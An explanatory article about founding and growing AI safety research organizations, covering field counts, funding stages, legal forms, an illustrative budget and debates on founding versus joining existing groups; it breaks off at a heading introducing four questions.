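# How new AI safety research organizations are founded and incubated

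## How a new AI safety organization comes into being

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Much of this research happens at universities and at the companies that build the systems. The rest happens at small independent organizations, most of them only a few years old. An *AI safety research organization* is a nonprofit, a company or a sponsored project (one that operates under another charity's legal status) whose main work is AI safety research.

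AI safety organizations do varied work. METR and Apollo Research run evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something dangerous or will deceive the people overseeing it. Goodfire and Transluce work on interpretability, the attempt to tell what a model is doing from its internal computations. Redwood Research studies AI control, which means ways to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is working against its users. They mostly produce papers, test suites and software.

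Founding an organization is only one way to get such research done. A university group forms around a professor and is staffed largely by students, who leave when they graduate. The university administers the grants, and projects have to produce theses and papers. A safety team inside an AI company can study unreleased models with far more computing power than outsiders can afford, but the employer decides what the team works on and what it may publish. These teams are also small compared with the rest of the company. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the industry's safety staff and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. An independent researcher on a grant answers to almost nobody, but the money covers one person for perhaps six months or a year, and the work ends when that person stops. An organization can hire,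 sign a lease, negotiate access to a company's models and continue after a founder leaves.

### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, September 2025) counted 67 active organizations doing technical research, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, and 49 working on policy, governance and advocacy, with about 500. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical staff and 100 others. In the curves he fitted to the technical data, the number of organizations grows by 24% a year and the number of staff by 21%. At those rates, the average technical organization has not grown, and the field has expanded by adding new organizations.

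McAleese's technical list goes beyond the definition above by including fourteen university groups, the safety teams of four AI companies, two government bodies, a student group and two people working alone. A rough sorting that removes these leaves 43 organizations, with about 330 staff in total and a median of five. Thirty-nine of the 43 were founded in 2021 or later. A few, such as MATS, a program that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, spend much of their effort on training.

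These numbers are rough because McAleese found organizations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then estimated staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with 10 staff, replied that the number was closer to 18 and that many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader of McAleese's post put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, where the list has 30. The estimates can also be too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 policy staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Other readers knew of dozens of organizations that the lists omit, so 43 is better treated as a minimum. The technical list also records only three closures, none of them an independent organization founded since 2021. Small groups that closed early probably never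 got onto it, so it is a poor guide to how often new organizations fail.

A newer count is partly available. In spring 2026 a contractor spent several weeks mapping the whole field for MATS and posted some impressions as *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. MATS was to publish the totals in a separate report. The notes are useful mainly for explaining why counting is hard. Funders appear as leaders or advisers at several organizations, so a simple headcount includes them more than once. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, not all of which work on AI. The contractor also kept finding abandoned websites, evidently started with enthusiasm, that had a statement of the problem and a contact address.

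### From an agenda to a renewed grant

An organization usually starts with one or two people and a *research agenda*, a connected set of questions and methods they plan to pursue for a year or more. At least one founder needs to be a *research lead*, someone who can choose the questions and direct other researchers' work on them. This is a different skill from doing good experiments on a question someone else has chosen. Founders who already work together may leave their employer as a team and continue related work independently, forming a *spin-out*. Occasionally the idea comes from a funder, which defines a project it wants to exist and then recruits someone to lead it. This is called *active grantmaking*. Either way, what is lost by founding an organization depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened otherwise, because a good research lead who starts one is usually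 giving up a useful job at another.

The next step is a trial period. *Pre-seed funding* is money to test an idea and assemble a team before a full launch, and the sums can be very small. One source is Manifund, a website where selected individuals each get a budget to give away. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows $5.1 million spread over 331 grants, an average of about $15,000. That pays for a few months of one person's time, which is enough to run a pilot experiment and for two founders to find out whether they can work together.

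Some founders spend this period in a program. An *incubator* helps people form a founding team and start an organization, often before there is an idea or a legal entity. An *accelerator* is a fixed-length program that speeds up organizations that already have a team and an idea. People in the field use the words loosely. *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory on AISafety.com, lists both kinds under "incubator". Its entries include Catalyze Impact, which matches co-founders and offers mentorship and seed funding, and Seldon Lab, a 12-week course in San Francisco for existing companies.

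A researcher can often accept a small grant in their own name, but to pay colleagues and accept larger sums, the project needs a legal entity that can employ people, sign contracts and meet a foundation's legal requirements. Many new projects rely on a *fiscal sponsor*, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own. According to a guide from the City of Chicago, the best time to approach a sponsor is after the founders have a plan and plausible funders, but before they ask anyone for donations. Founders who wait until a donor is ready to give may have no way to accept the money.

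*Seed funding* is the first money meant to launch an organization and run it for a year or more. Nonprofits generally get it from foundations and wealthy individuals, above all from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Companies get it mostly from investors. The amount determines the organization's *runway*, which is how many months it can operate on the money it has, and therefore how quickly it has to work.

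The founders can now hire, typically researchers or engineers first and then someone to handle payroll, contracts and recruitment. One bad hire can do a lot of harm when the staff is only about five people. Besides its scientific value, the first published result, whether a paper, a test or a piece of software, gives the seed funders work to judge when they decide whether to renew their funding. When they made the first grant, they had little to go on except the founders' records and a proposal.

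Renewal funding varies widely in size. In April 2026, a Manifund donor gave Lyptus Research $100,000 labeled as bridge funding, which is money to keep a group going until a larger grant arrives. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, founded in 2021, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

Real organizations skip or reorder these steps. A company doesn't need a fiscal sponsor, a spin-out may start with its first result already published, and some founders get seed money without a trial.

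### Three legal forms

A founder in the United States chooses among three arrangements, and most other countries have rough equivalents. The first is to set up a charity with 501(c)(3) status, which lets it receive tax-deductible gifts and most foundation grants. To get that status, the founder has to incorporate, appoint a board and apply to the tax authority, which can take months.

Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* explains that fiscal sponsorship lets a project's leaders raise money without waiting to form a public charity that they control. In return, they give up some control, and the contract determines how much. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two common types. Under comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project becomes a program of the sponsor, which employs the staff and owns the assets,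 and the sponsor's board makes the final decisions. Under a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the project remains a separate entity that runs itself, and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants. Fees are typically 10–15% for Model A and 4–9% for Model C.

The remaining option is a for-profit company, often a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Customers and investors can fund growth that donors would not. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares AI safety to cybersecurity, an industry worth some $300 billion that makes money by protecting the internet economy. The public purpose is a limited safeguard because under Delaware law, which governs many American startups, only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

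| Form | Who can fund it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Own charity, 501(c)(3) | Individual donors, foundations, government grants | Its own board, which can dismiss the founders; nobody owns it |
| Sponsored project | The same donors and foundations, paying through the sponsor | Model A: the sponsor's board. Model C: the founders, with the sponsor overseeing how they spend its grants |
| Company or PBC | Investors, customers, and some foundations | Shareholders, through the board they elect; at first these are mostly the founders |

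The funding categories overlap more than the table suggests. Macroscopic Ventures, which the *Founder Toolkit* lists as an investor, both makes grants to nonprofits and invests in companies, as does the Astera Foundation. Halcyon Futures, an incubator, helped launch both a company, Goodfire, and a nonprofit, Transluce.

An organization can change its initial legal structure, although doing so can start an argument. Ought, a charity that studied how to use AI to improve reasoning, spun out a research tool called Elicit as a PBC in September 2023, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. Elicit later raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* raise the question of how Ought's donors felt about paying for the research behind a for-profit company. Austin Chen, a friend of Elicit's founders, replied that they were probably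 pleased. He estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime and got $8 million back by selling its Elicit shares, which it can now spend on its charitable mission. That answers the financial complaint fairly well, but only the donors could say whether they wanted a product company in place of a research group.

### An illustrative first-year budget

The figures below are for a hypothetical organization in an expensive American city, under a comprehensive sponsor. It has five people, the median size in McAleese's list, who all start on the first day.

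| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two founders | $150,000 each | $300,000 |
| Two researchers | $130,000 each | $260,000 |
| One operations manager | | $100,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 20% of salaries | $132,000 |
| Compute | Rented chips and paid access to models | $120,000 |
| Office | Five desks at $1,000 a month | $60,000 |
| Travel, equipment, insurance, legal advice | | $48,000 |
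| **Total before the sponsor's fee** | | **$1,020,000** |

Spending therefore runs at $85,000 a month. Suppose the founders raise a seed grant of $1.5 million and the sponsor takes 10% when the money arrives, the lowest fee in the range that Northeastern University School of Law gives. The fee is $150,000, which brings the first year's total cost to $1.17 million. The remaining $1.35 million gives the project a runway of just under 16 months.

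Staff account for 78% of expenses before the fee. Employing one fewer researcher would extend the runway to 19 months. Doubling the compute budget would shorten it to about 14 months, and a 15% fee would shorten it to 15 months. The average Manifund grant would fund this organization for less than six days, so founders who have done well on small grants still need to raise much more for seed funding.

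Founders with sixteen months of money also have to apply for renewal well before it runs out. If a funder needs four months to decide, and the founders want three months of money in reserve so that they can close down decently if the answer is no, they have to apply around month nine. Starting the three employees in month five, which is more realistic, saves $156,000 and delays the application to nearly month eleven. But the full team will then have worked together for less than seven months when the founders have to show what it can do.

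### Four views on adding capacity

People who agree that the field needs more research capacity disagree about where to put it. Some want many new small organizations. Ryan Kidd, in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), argues for raising founders' status and making it easier to start, and Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, call the field "at least partly bottlenecked by a lack of orgs". Others want capable people to join or expand existing organizations, since competent management and a reputation with funders take years to build. There is also a case for founding one or a very few large organizations, with the staff and computing power for projects that a team of five could not attempt. Some would copy how investors build startups and biotech firms, including *venture creation*, in which an investor develops an idea in-house,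 forms a company around it and recruits its managers.

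## The case for founding many more organizations

Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) makes the fullest argument for founding many more organizations. Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, and he warned readers that this made him biased. He thought a capable person should ordinarily join an existing organization and help it grow, but he considered AI safety an exception because the field was turning away so many able people.

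Hobbhahn's evidence came mostly from what he had seen of hiring. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations. Many of them could work at companies such as Google or Meta, or already did. Training programs such as MATS were also rejecting people he considered good enough. Some of these people could get a grant and work alone, but he regarded that as a stopgap. Few people with families or established careers would take the risk, and most people prefer working in a team.

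Existing organizations weren't growing fast enough to employ these people, so he concluded that others had to start new ones, even if more than half failed. Most of the staff would otherwise not be working on safety, so the field would lose little by letting them try, and if their employer closed, they could take their new skills elsewhere. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people a starter package of $100,000–300,000 per person, to last about a year.

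This is convincing for junior staff, but less so for founders, because a failed organization uses up a year or two that a research lead could have spent on useful work elsewhere. Hobbhahn partly conceded this by advising people who already work at an organization to stay there in nearly all cases. Funders' time is also scarce. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants, replied that new organizations had to clear a higher bar than other applicants.

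### How many people are there for each place?

Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many people able to contribute as there were places for them. The low figure covers only people who could do something useful within a month of starting work, while the high figure also includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He said he had no solid method and hoped someone else would do the estimate properly. He based it on his impressions of Apollo's applicants, of people whom training programs and AI companies had rejected, and of conversations with other employers. He could easily have counted the same person several times, because Apollo's applicants have often applied to MATS and Anthropic too. The figure of 20 also assumes there are enough mentors, which critics of his proposal dispute.

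MATS has since published numbers that allow a rough check. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 cohort, when 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. Mentors invited 519 applicants to a test or interview, about four for each place, and put 189 on their ranked lists, or one and a half for each place. Both ratios probably understate how many applicants could contribute, because mentors know that places are limited and scoring by a language model had removed 1,399 applicants before any mentor reviewed them. But twenty able people for each place would be 2,520 people, more than the total number of applicants, so for this program at least, the bottom of Hobbhahn's range is much more plausible than the top.

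### The growth arithmetic

Hobbhahn also argued that a problem the size of AI alignment needed roughly a thousand times more people. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo program about 400,000, while he estimated that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on aligning AI. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was then about 2040, which left about five years for each of three tenfold increases. But Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or sooner, and he wanted the first hundredfold increase within three to five years so that people had time to gain expertise. He therefore preferred tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could grow the field tenfold in about four years, but that doing it in two would probably require new ones.

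If a field grows tenfold in *n* years, its annual growth rate is 10^(1/*n*) − 1. The table applies this to an existing organization of 20 people, assuming nobody leaves.

| Time to grow tenfold | Growth per year | Staff after one year | Share of them hired that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 58% | 32 | 37% |
| 4 years | 78% | 36 | 44% |
| 2 years | 216% | 63 | 68% |

At 58% annual growth, five employees have to train three newcomers between them each year. That is hard work, but successful startups do it. At 216%, each employee has to train more than two newcomers, and a year later those newcomers have to train more than two each. At that rate, the organization would grow from 20 people to 200 in two years.

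New organizations would also struggle to supply that growth. McAleese counted roughly 600 technical staff in 2025, so growth of 216% would add about 1,300 in a year. Even if every existing group doubled in size, about 700 people would still need jobs. Employing them in organizations of five would require about 140 new organizations, each with its own research lead. McAleese found fewer than 70 active technical organizations in total.

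Much of the urgency comes from Hobbhahn's wish for most of the growth to happen early. A thousandfold increase spread evenly from 2023 to 2033 means doubling every year, less than half his preferred rate. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also loose, since most of its workers built or ran plants and did no research. The field has grown more slowly than any rate in the table. McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of 40% a year, and his technical figures imply only 26%.

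### Kidd's figures from MATS

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and also thinks that people worried about AI tend to be too cautious to found things, offered a different measure of the mismatch in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He reported that applications from would-be mentors were growing 2.2 times a year and applications from would-be fellows, the program's trainees, 1.8 times. The number of researchers deployed was growing only 1.25 times. Over three years these rates compound to:

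- 10.6 times as many mentor applications (2.2³)
- 5.8 times as many fellow applications (1.8³)
- 2.0 times as many deployed researchers (1.25³)

By the end of the period, there would be three times as many applicants per deployed researcher as at the start, and more than five times as many would-be mentors.

The figure for fellows now looks too high. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026, or about 37% a year. At that rate, applications would grow to 2.6 times their starting number in three years. If the number of deployed researchers kept growing at Kidd's rate, applicants per researcher would rise by about 30% over the same period instead of tripling. MATS has also been expanding, and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

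### Too few agendas, too few mentors

Some critics say the field is short of research agendas worth pursuing and people able to lead them, so more organizations would mean more teams without a good idea. Hobbhahn replied that people can learn research leadership, and that he knew many who had never led research but could run an agenda for three to ten people. A new group could spend its first year replicating or extending others' work, or doing projects that established organizations wanted to hand off. Kidd added that several existing agendas, including AI control, had room for many more researchers.

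Hobbhahn named two fairly junior researchers whose ideas he would have backed with at least $500,000 each. Both ideas led to organizations, Timaeus and Cadenza Labs, which McAleese listed as active in 2025 with eight and three staff. So at least two fairly junior researchers could start organizations that lasted two years, though Hobbhahn picked them because they already had promising ideas. The suggestion that a group can begin without an agenda is weaker. Replication is useful, but a team copying someone else's work could usually do it at that person's organization, with better supervision. One commenter on Kidd's post made the related argument that founders should work on neglected problems instead of starting the fifth evaluations company. Kidd disagreed, because he counted only three or four evaluation organizations of decent size and thought competition would do no harm.

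The evidence on whether mentors are scarce is mixed. For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS expected to take 80 fellows, but the 87 people who applied to be mentors wanted 223 in total. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Yet when John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, a lack of senior people to supervise juniors came up as a major bottleneck. Organizations that could afford more juniors weren't hiring them because each senior researcher could supervise only a few well.

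These findings are compatible, because mentoring a fellow for a few months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. MATS also provides housing, computing power and research managers, and many of its mentors have full-time jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that they may not want to leave. Hobbhahn answered that every senior person was once junior, and that new organizations give people somewhere to learn to mentor. He is right over several years, but in the first year a new organization adds supervision only if its founder was supervising few people before, which isn't true of a research lead who leaves a team of six to found a team of five.

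### If a few people do most of the good

Another objection is that a few exceptional researchers will produce most of the valuable work, so rejecting the others does little harm as long as those few have jobs. MATS staff who reviewed the summer 2023 program found it plausible that between one and five of its participants would account for most of its impact.

Hobbhahn gave several answers, and the strongest is that nobody can tell in advance who the exceptional people are. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Application data explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in another and 26% in a third. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to the ratings. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, though, so these results are weak evidence about how many good researchers it rejected.

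He also argued that the best people achieve more with a team around them. That seems true, but it is equally a reason to enlarge the organizations they already work for. His remaining point was that the same reasoning could justify stopping at 500 researchers, 10,000 or a million. This shows that 500 isn't a special number. But if talent is very unequal, each additional researcher is likely to add less than the last, and at some point a new researcher adds too little to justify a research lead's time.

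### Diluted quality

Several people worry that rapid growth would lower the field's standards. Kidd traced funders' caution partly to an influential 2022 memo that made this argument against building a mass movement. He admitted he didn't really understand the concern. Training programs can keep their standards high, forum moderators can make weak posts less visible, and funders can slow growth if it goes badly. Even if the average researcher got worse, he expected the total amount of good work to rise.

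Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied under Kidd's post that filtering is not so easy. He argued that the people a field rejects stay around and learn to imitate whatever the selectors are looking for, which makes every signal of quality less reliable, and that some of them press for lower standards. He thought this had already happened at MATS, where he said the median participant had got worse over several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of a recent program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

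Kidd said this was wrong. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. Habryka answered that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate, since it means more people are trying to get past the selectors. He suspected the ratings were rising because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill.

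MATS's later analysis doesn't fully support either Kidd or Habryka. Average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, and were unrelated to the coding scores that Kidd cited. The ratings don't settle Habryka's complaint either, because mentors judge fellows by the skills the mentors need, and Kidd agreed that more mentors now care mainly about carrying out research. One person who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had slipped slightly, with fewer outstanding people but also fewer very weak ones. That person's impression was that most of the eighth cohort worried about existential risk, and that a few, far short of half, seemed never to have thought about it.

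Another commenter pointed out that newcomers learn a field's knowledge and habits from those already in it, which stops working if too many arrive at once. If the field grows 40% a year, roughly its rate so far, newcomers make up 29% of the staff at the end of each year. At Hobbhahn's preferred rate, tenfold in two years, they make up 68%. The objection is therefore serious at Hobbhahn's rate but fairly weak at the present one.

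A poor grasp of the risks is also more serious in a founder than in an employee. A researcher can still do good work under a manager who understands the risks, but a founder who doesn't understand them chooses the wrong problem for everyone they hire, and a nonprofit has no customers who would leave and force a correction. Kidd's filters were mostly designed to choose fellows, so they offer little protection against founders like this.

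### Speeding up AI capabilities

A new safety organization might also make AI more capable without making it safer. Hobbhahn thought funders could reduce this risk by choosing leaders with a record of caring about safety, and organizations could reduce it by being careful about what they publish. He added that any group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model close to the most advanced ones anyway.

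The point about money is true, but there are cheaper ways to contribute. A small company can build reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks used to train models, and sell them to AI companies. Habryka expected this to be a common result of encouraging young people to found something in AI safety. Kidd knew of only two such startups from the field, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become profitable and that many more such startups would follow.

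Even if Kidd's count is right, counting organizations is a poor way to measure this risk, because one large mistake could outweigh many small successes. Hobbhahn himself gave the example of OpenAI, which received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and became one of the biggest developers of advanced AI. His advice to look at the leaders' records is sensible, but it might not have prevented that grant. The danger is lower for a group that studies existing models and has nothing to sell to AI companies, and funders can check both from a proposal.

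### Rejections and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Getting into the field has become harder since Hobbhahn wrote. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She still expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of everyone working in the field a year earlier. Some people will be counted more than once, since fellows often go from one program to another. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 11% had done another fellowship afterwards.

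People who get into the established programs mostly stay in the field. Clay's preliminary figure was about 80%, and MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni were working on capabilities at leading AI companies. Hobbhahn's benchmark was that at least half of MATS fellows should find a job immediately after the program, which he said was far from happening in 2023. According to the Longterm Wiki, 49% of alumni surveyed in 2024 had formal alignment jobs and another 29% were doing independent research, but the jobs may have taken them months to find. Many fellows now put off their job search, because MATS gave 75% of a recent cohort a place in its six-month extension.

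These placement rates come from smaller cohorts than today's. If 80% of the 2026 fellows also wanted to stay, between 1,600 and 2,000 people would need a place, but 40% growth on McAleese's total would create only about 440 places. Universities and AI companies he didn't count will take some of the fellows, and others will do a second fellowship. Even so, the placement rate will fall unless hiring speeds up a great deal.

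Hobbhahn's claim was about people who don't get in, and alumni surveys leave them out. But MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-time ones, so it was probably rejecting some people who were good or nearly good enough. Job seekers describe a similar problem. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, wrote that each new post on a popular job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials.

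An employer may want few of its applicants even when many have good credentials. Żurek heard that jobs for generalists, such as running operations or programs, often attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the organization's expectations. She also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus of twenty to one. The organizations Teichman interviewed expected that within two to five years, as AI took over more technical work, they would need fewer juniors to do it and more people who can choose good problems and check what the AI has done. Most of the applicants Hobbhahn wanted new organizations to hire were looking for junior jobs.

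## The case for joining or enlarging an existing organization

A person able to start an AI safety organization could usually get a senior job at an existing one instead. They might well get more done there, because the organization already has accountants, funders' trust and access to models.

### What an existing organization already has

*Downsides of small organizations in EA* (Ozzie Gooen, 2023) describes the advantages of larger organizations. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and it has supplied much of AI safety's funding and staff. Gooen noticed that a few large donors were funding many tiny nonprofits, and he thought the movement was getting many of the drawbacks of small organizations and few of the benefits. He wrote the essay quickly and warned readers not to rely on it too heavily, but he had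 first-hand experience of the problem. He had spent months on tasks like choosing accountants and setting up payments for QURI, his two-person research group.

Administration takes money as well as time. In the illustrative first-year budget for a five-person organization, the operations manager and the sponsor's fee take about a fifth of the grant. A 40-person organization that hired the other four people would need some extra administration, but probably not another full-time employee to handle it.

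Gooen also valued the flexibility of large organizations, where a manager can move good people onto an urgent project at short notice. Amazon built the first version of its Prime service in under two months, which he credited largely to Jeff Bezos's power to assign the right people quickly. Nobody has that power over ten separate nonprofits, each with its own mission statement, grant agreements and director who manages the relationship with funders. An employee of one of these nonprofits who wants to try another team has to resign and apply elsewhere, which Gooen thought could take two to six months or more. In AI safety, a new model can make a project pointless within months. A large organization can then give the team other work, while a group that raised money for one agenda may have to persuade its funder before changing course.

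Ending a project is also less painful when the staff have other work to move to. A small nonprofit should close when its mission no longer makes sense, but Gooen thought its leaders more often found reasons to continue. If one funder rejects them after months of deliberation, they try one or two more, and some groups continue with little funding after most of the staff have left or lost confidence. The board is supposed to step in, but its members usually serve part-time, often unpaid, and the team they oversee has typically chosen them.

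Some research is possible only inside an AI company. The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 distinguished inventing a safety technique from building it into a product. Building it in means, for example, making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and outsiders have no way to study that. But the companies mostly fill the jobs that involve this work from their own engineering staff, so an outside researcher can't count on getting one.

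Gooen's answers to his critics are less convincing. He countered the view that startups are more efficient than big companies by noting that all the companies backed by the startup accelerator Y Combinator had grown to a combined value of $600 billion since 2005, while Apple alone had grown from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion. But he picked Apple knowing how much it had grown, and most large companies of 2005 grew far less.

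The 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, was harder for Gooen to answer. It seriously harmed Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many EA projects, and the trouble spread to projects with no connection to FTX. Gooen replied that the Gates Foundation manages with about 1,600 staff, so Effective Ventures could hardly have been too big. His example shows that large nonprofits can work, but the projects suffered because they shared a legal entity and a name. A team that joins any existing organization takes on some of that risk.

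One reader objected that founders work much harder because the organization is theirs. Gooen partly agreed, saying he would be less motivated if he ran QURI inside a mediocre organization. But he had begun the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and liked much about it. He left largely because the university was a bad place for programming projects.

He did think some new nonprofits were justified, for example when the job is largely to evaluate other organizations, or when a project would create serious legal or reputational risks for its host. The evaluation exception applies to a good deal of AI safety work, since a group that tests whether a company's models are dangerous shouldn't belong to that company. The group could still belong to a larger independent tester, so the exception is a reason to stay outside the AI companies but has little bearing on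 how large the organization should be.

### Can existing organizations absorb a founder?

A would-be founder gains little from the advantages of a large organization if they have little to manage there. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post guessed that most people capable of founding an organization could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one, and would have more impact there. Hobbhahn replied that this depended on how much they would get to manage. At the pace organizations were hiring in 2023, he doubted anyone could build a team at an existing one as quickly as at a new one. It also depended on whether any employer wanted their agenda, since they could hardly pursue it as a manager otherwise. He added that joining was the better path if a handful of organizations with 100 to 500 people in total were enough for the problem, but he didn't believe they were.

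The commenter questioned the point about speed. Economists often assume that a company's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. If so, larger organizations add more people. At 20% a year, an organization of 40 adds eight people and an organization of five adds one. This is right for organizations as a whole, but a founder cares about the team they would lead. The eight newcomers may go to four different managers, while a new organization can grow from nobody to five people in its first year. Another reader pointed out that many people live where there is no AI safety organization and can't or won't move.

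Hobbhahn largely agreed with the commenter about people who already work in the field, so he advised nearly all of them to stay in their jobs. His example of an exception was someone who met both of his conditions, with an agenda that could occupy many more people and a current organization that can't put them in a position to develop it.

Magdalena Wache, who also commented, had changed her mind in favor of new organizations. She used to think it was better to enlarge existing ones, because they already had management and operations in place and more people could work together. Yet they weren't simply hiring more people, so she talked to a few of their staff and came to think that growth was much harder than it looked. Larger organizations are harder to manage, take longer to change direction, and may save less on operations than she had assumed, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation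 of the others. She saw a sign of the same difficulties in industry, where companies press people to work longer hours instead of hiring more part-timers. That evidence is weak, because companies also have to train each extra employee and often pay for their benefits.

A large organization can reassign three people in a week and still take a year to change its strategy, so Wache and Gooen can both be right about flexibility, though they seem to disagree. Being slow to change strategy is mainly a problem for someone who arrives with a new agenda.

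Later evidence supports Wache's view that it is hard for organizations to grow. Senior supervisors were scarce, and MATS Research also heard of larger organizations that had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules.

By 2026, many organizations already planned to grow quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, mentions one AI safety nonprofit that intends to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Creating those 40 new jobs through new organizations of five people each would require eight sets of founders. But someone has to manage the growth, and in two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, organizations said their hardest jobs to fill were in senior management and operations, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff.

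The guide acknowledges that people who can do those jobs are often the ones who could start an organization. This makes the case for joining much stronger than it was in 2023. A good chief operating officer might enable a 40-person organization to hire dozens more people, but would probably employ only about five in the first year of a new one.

The case is less persuasive for research leads. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* examined three years of advertisements from 80,000 Hours' job board. Leadership jobs most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and research skill was not very important. Organizations may recruit research leads privately, so the advertisements could understate demand for them. Still, a shortage of managers doesn't necessarily mean there is a job for someone whose main talent is choosing research questions.

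### Advice to would-be founders

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd recommended considering both joining and founding an organization. He said there were important gaps for new organizations to fill and plenty of money to start them. But he thought entrepreneurial people were a little biased against joining, because creating something from nothing is more satisfying than making someone else's organization 5% more effective. At an organization of 40, 5% is the work of two people. A founder whose five-person group lasts for years may well contribute more than that, but one whose group closes after a year probably won't.

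Kidd thinks AI safety has the opposite bias and gives researchers more status than founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he complained that 80,000 Hours' page on founding, *Founder of new projects tackling top problems*, felt like a stub. On that page, 80,000 Hours is enthusiastic about founding for people with a compelling idea and the right temperament. It is less enthusiastic about people who decide to become entrepreneurs and then look for an idea, because they often settle on one that sounds reasonable but isn't especially good. It suggests that they work in the field first, ideally as generalists at a small, fast-growing organization. On this view, a job also prepares people to found an organization, because it teaches them how to run one and gives them a chance to notice what is missing.

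Although Coefficient Giving issued a call for founders in 2026, it also advises some people against starting a new organization. It says that anyone who isn't ready to commit considerable time over several years should consider a job on an important team. Some projects also suit an existing organization better, because they benefit from scale or depend on expertise, relationships, a reputation or scarce resources that it already has. Coefficient strongly recommends talking to people who may already be working on the problem, and considers this a good use of pre-seed money. Founders who then decide against a new organization can ask Coefficient to fund a new team at an existing one.

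This last option avoids many of the drawbacks of both paths. It spares the employer from raising the money and the research lead from finding an accountant. Gooen proposed a similar arrangement in 2023, in which new teams experiment inside a larger organization, good people move elsewhere if the project fails, and the team can become independent later if there is a strong reason to. The host still has to agree, though, and someone senior has to have time for the new team.

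The personal drawbacks of founding are also easy to underrate. In *Should you start a nonprofit or join one* (2026), a co-founder of the animal welfare nonprofit Hive recalls having no pension or benefits for the first few years. Low pay is less of a problem in AI safety, where Coefficient offers to fund competitive salaries. But while an employee can leave after a few weeks' notice, a sole founder may need about twelve months to train a successor and hand over relationships with donors. The Hive co-founder knows someone who started a research organization, would much rather just do research, and can't find anyone to take over. A research lead who founds a successful organization can therefore end up doing less research for several years.

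Founding an organization can help a career a great deal, but the Hive co-founder considers it riskier than joining one because the benefit depends on how others judge the new organization. People also find it hard to tell afterwards whether they chose well. In *I'm glad I joined an experienced 20 person organization*, a Centre for Effective Altruism employee who had considered independent AI research and starting a project was only about 60% sure that taking the job had been right.

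### Four questions to ask before founding

Someone choosing between the two can work through four questions, roughly in this order.

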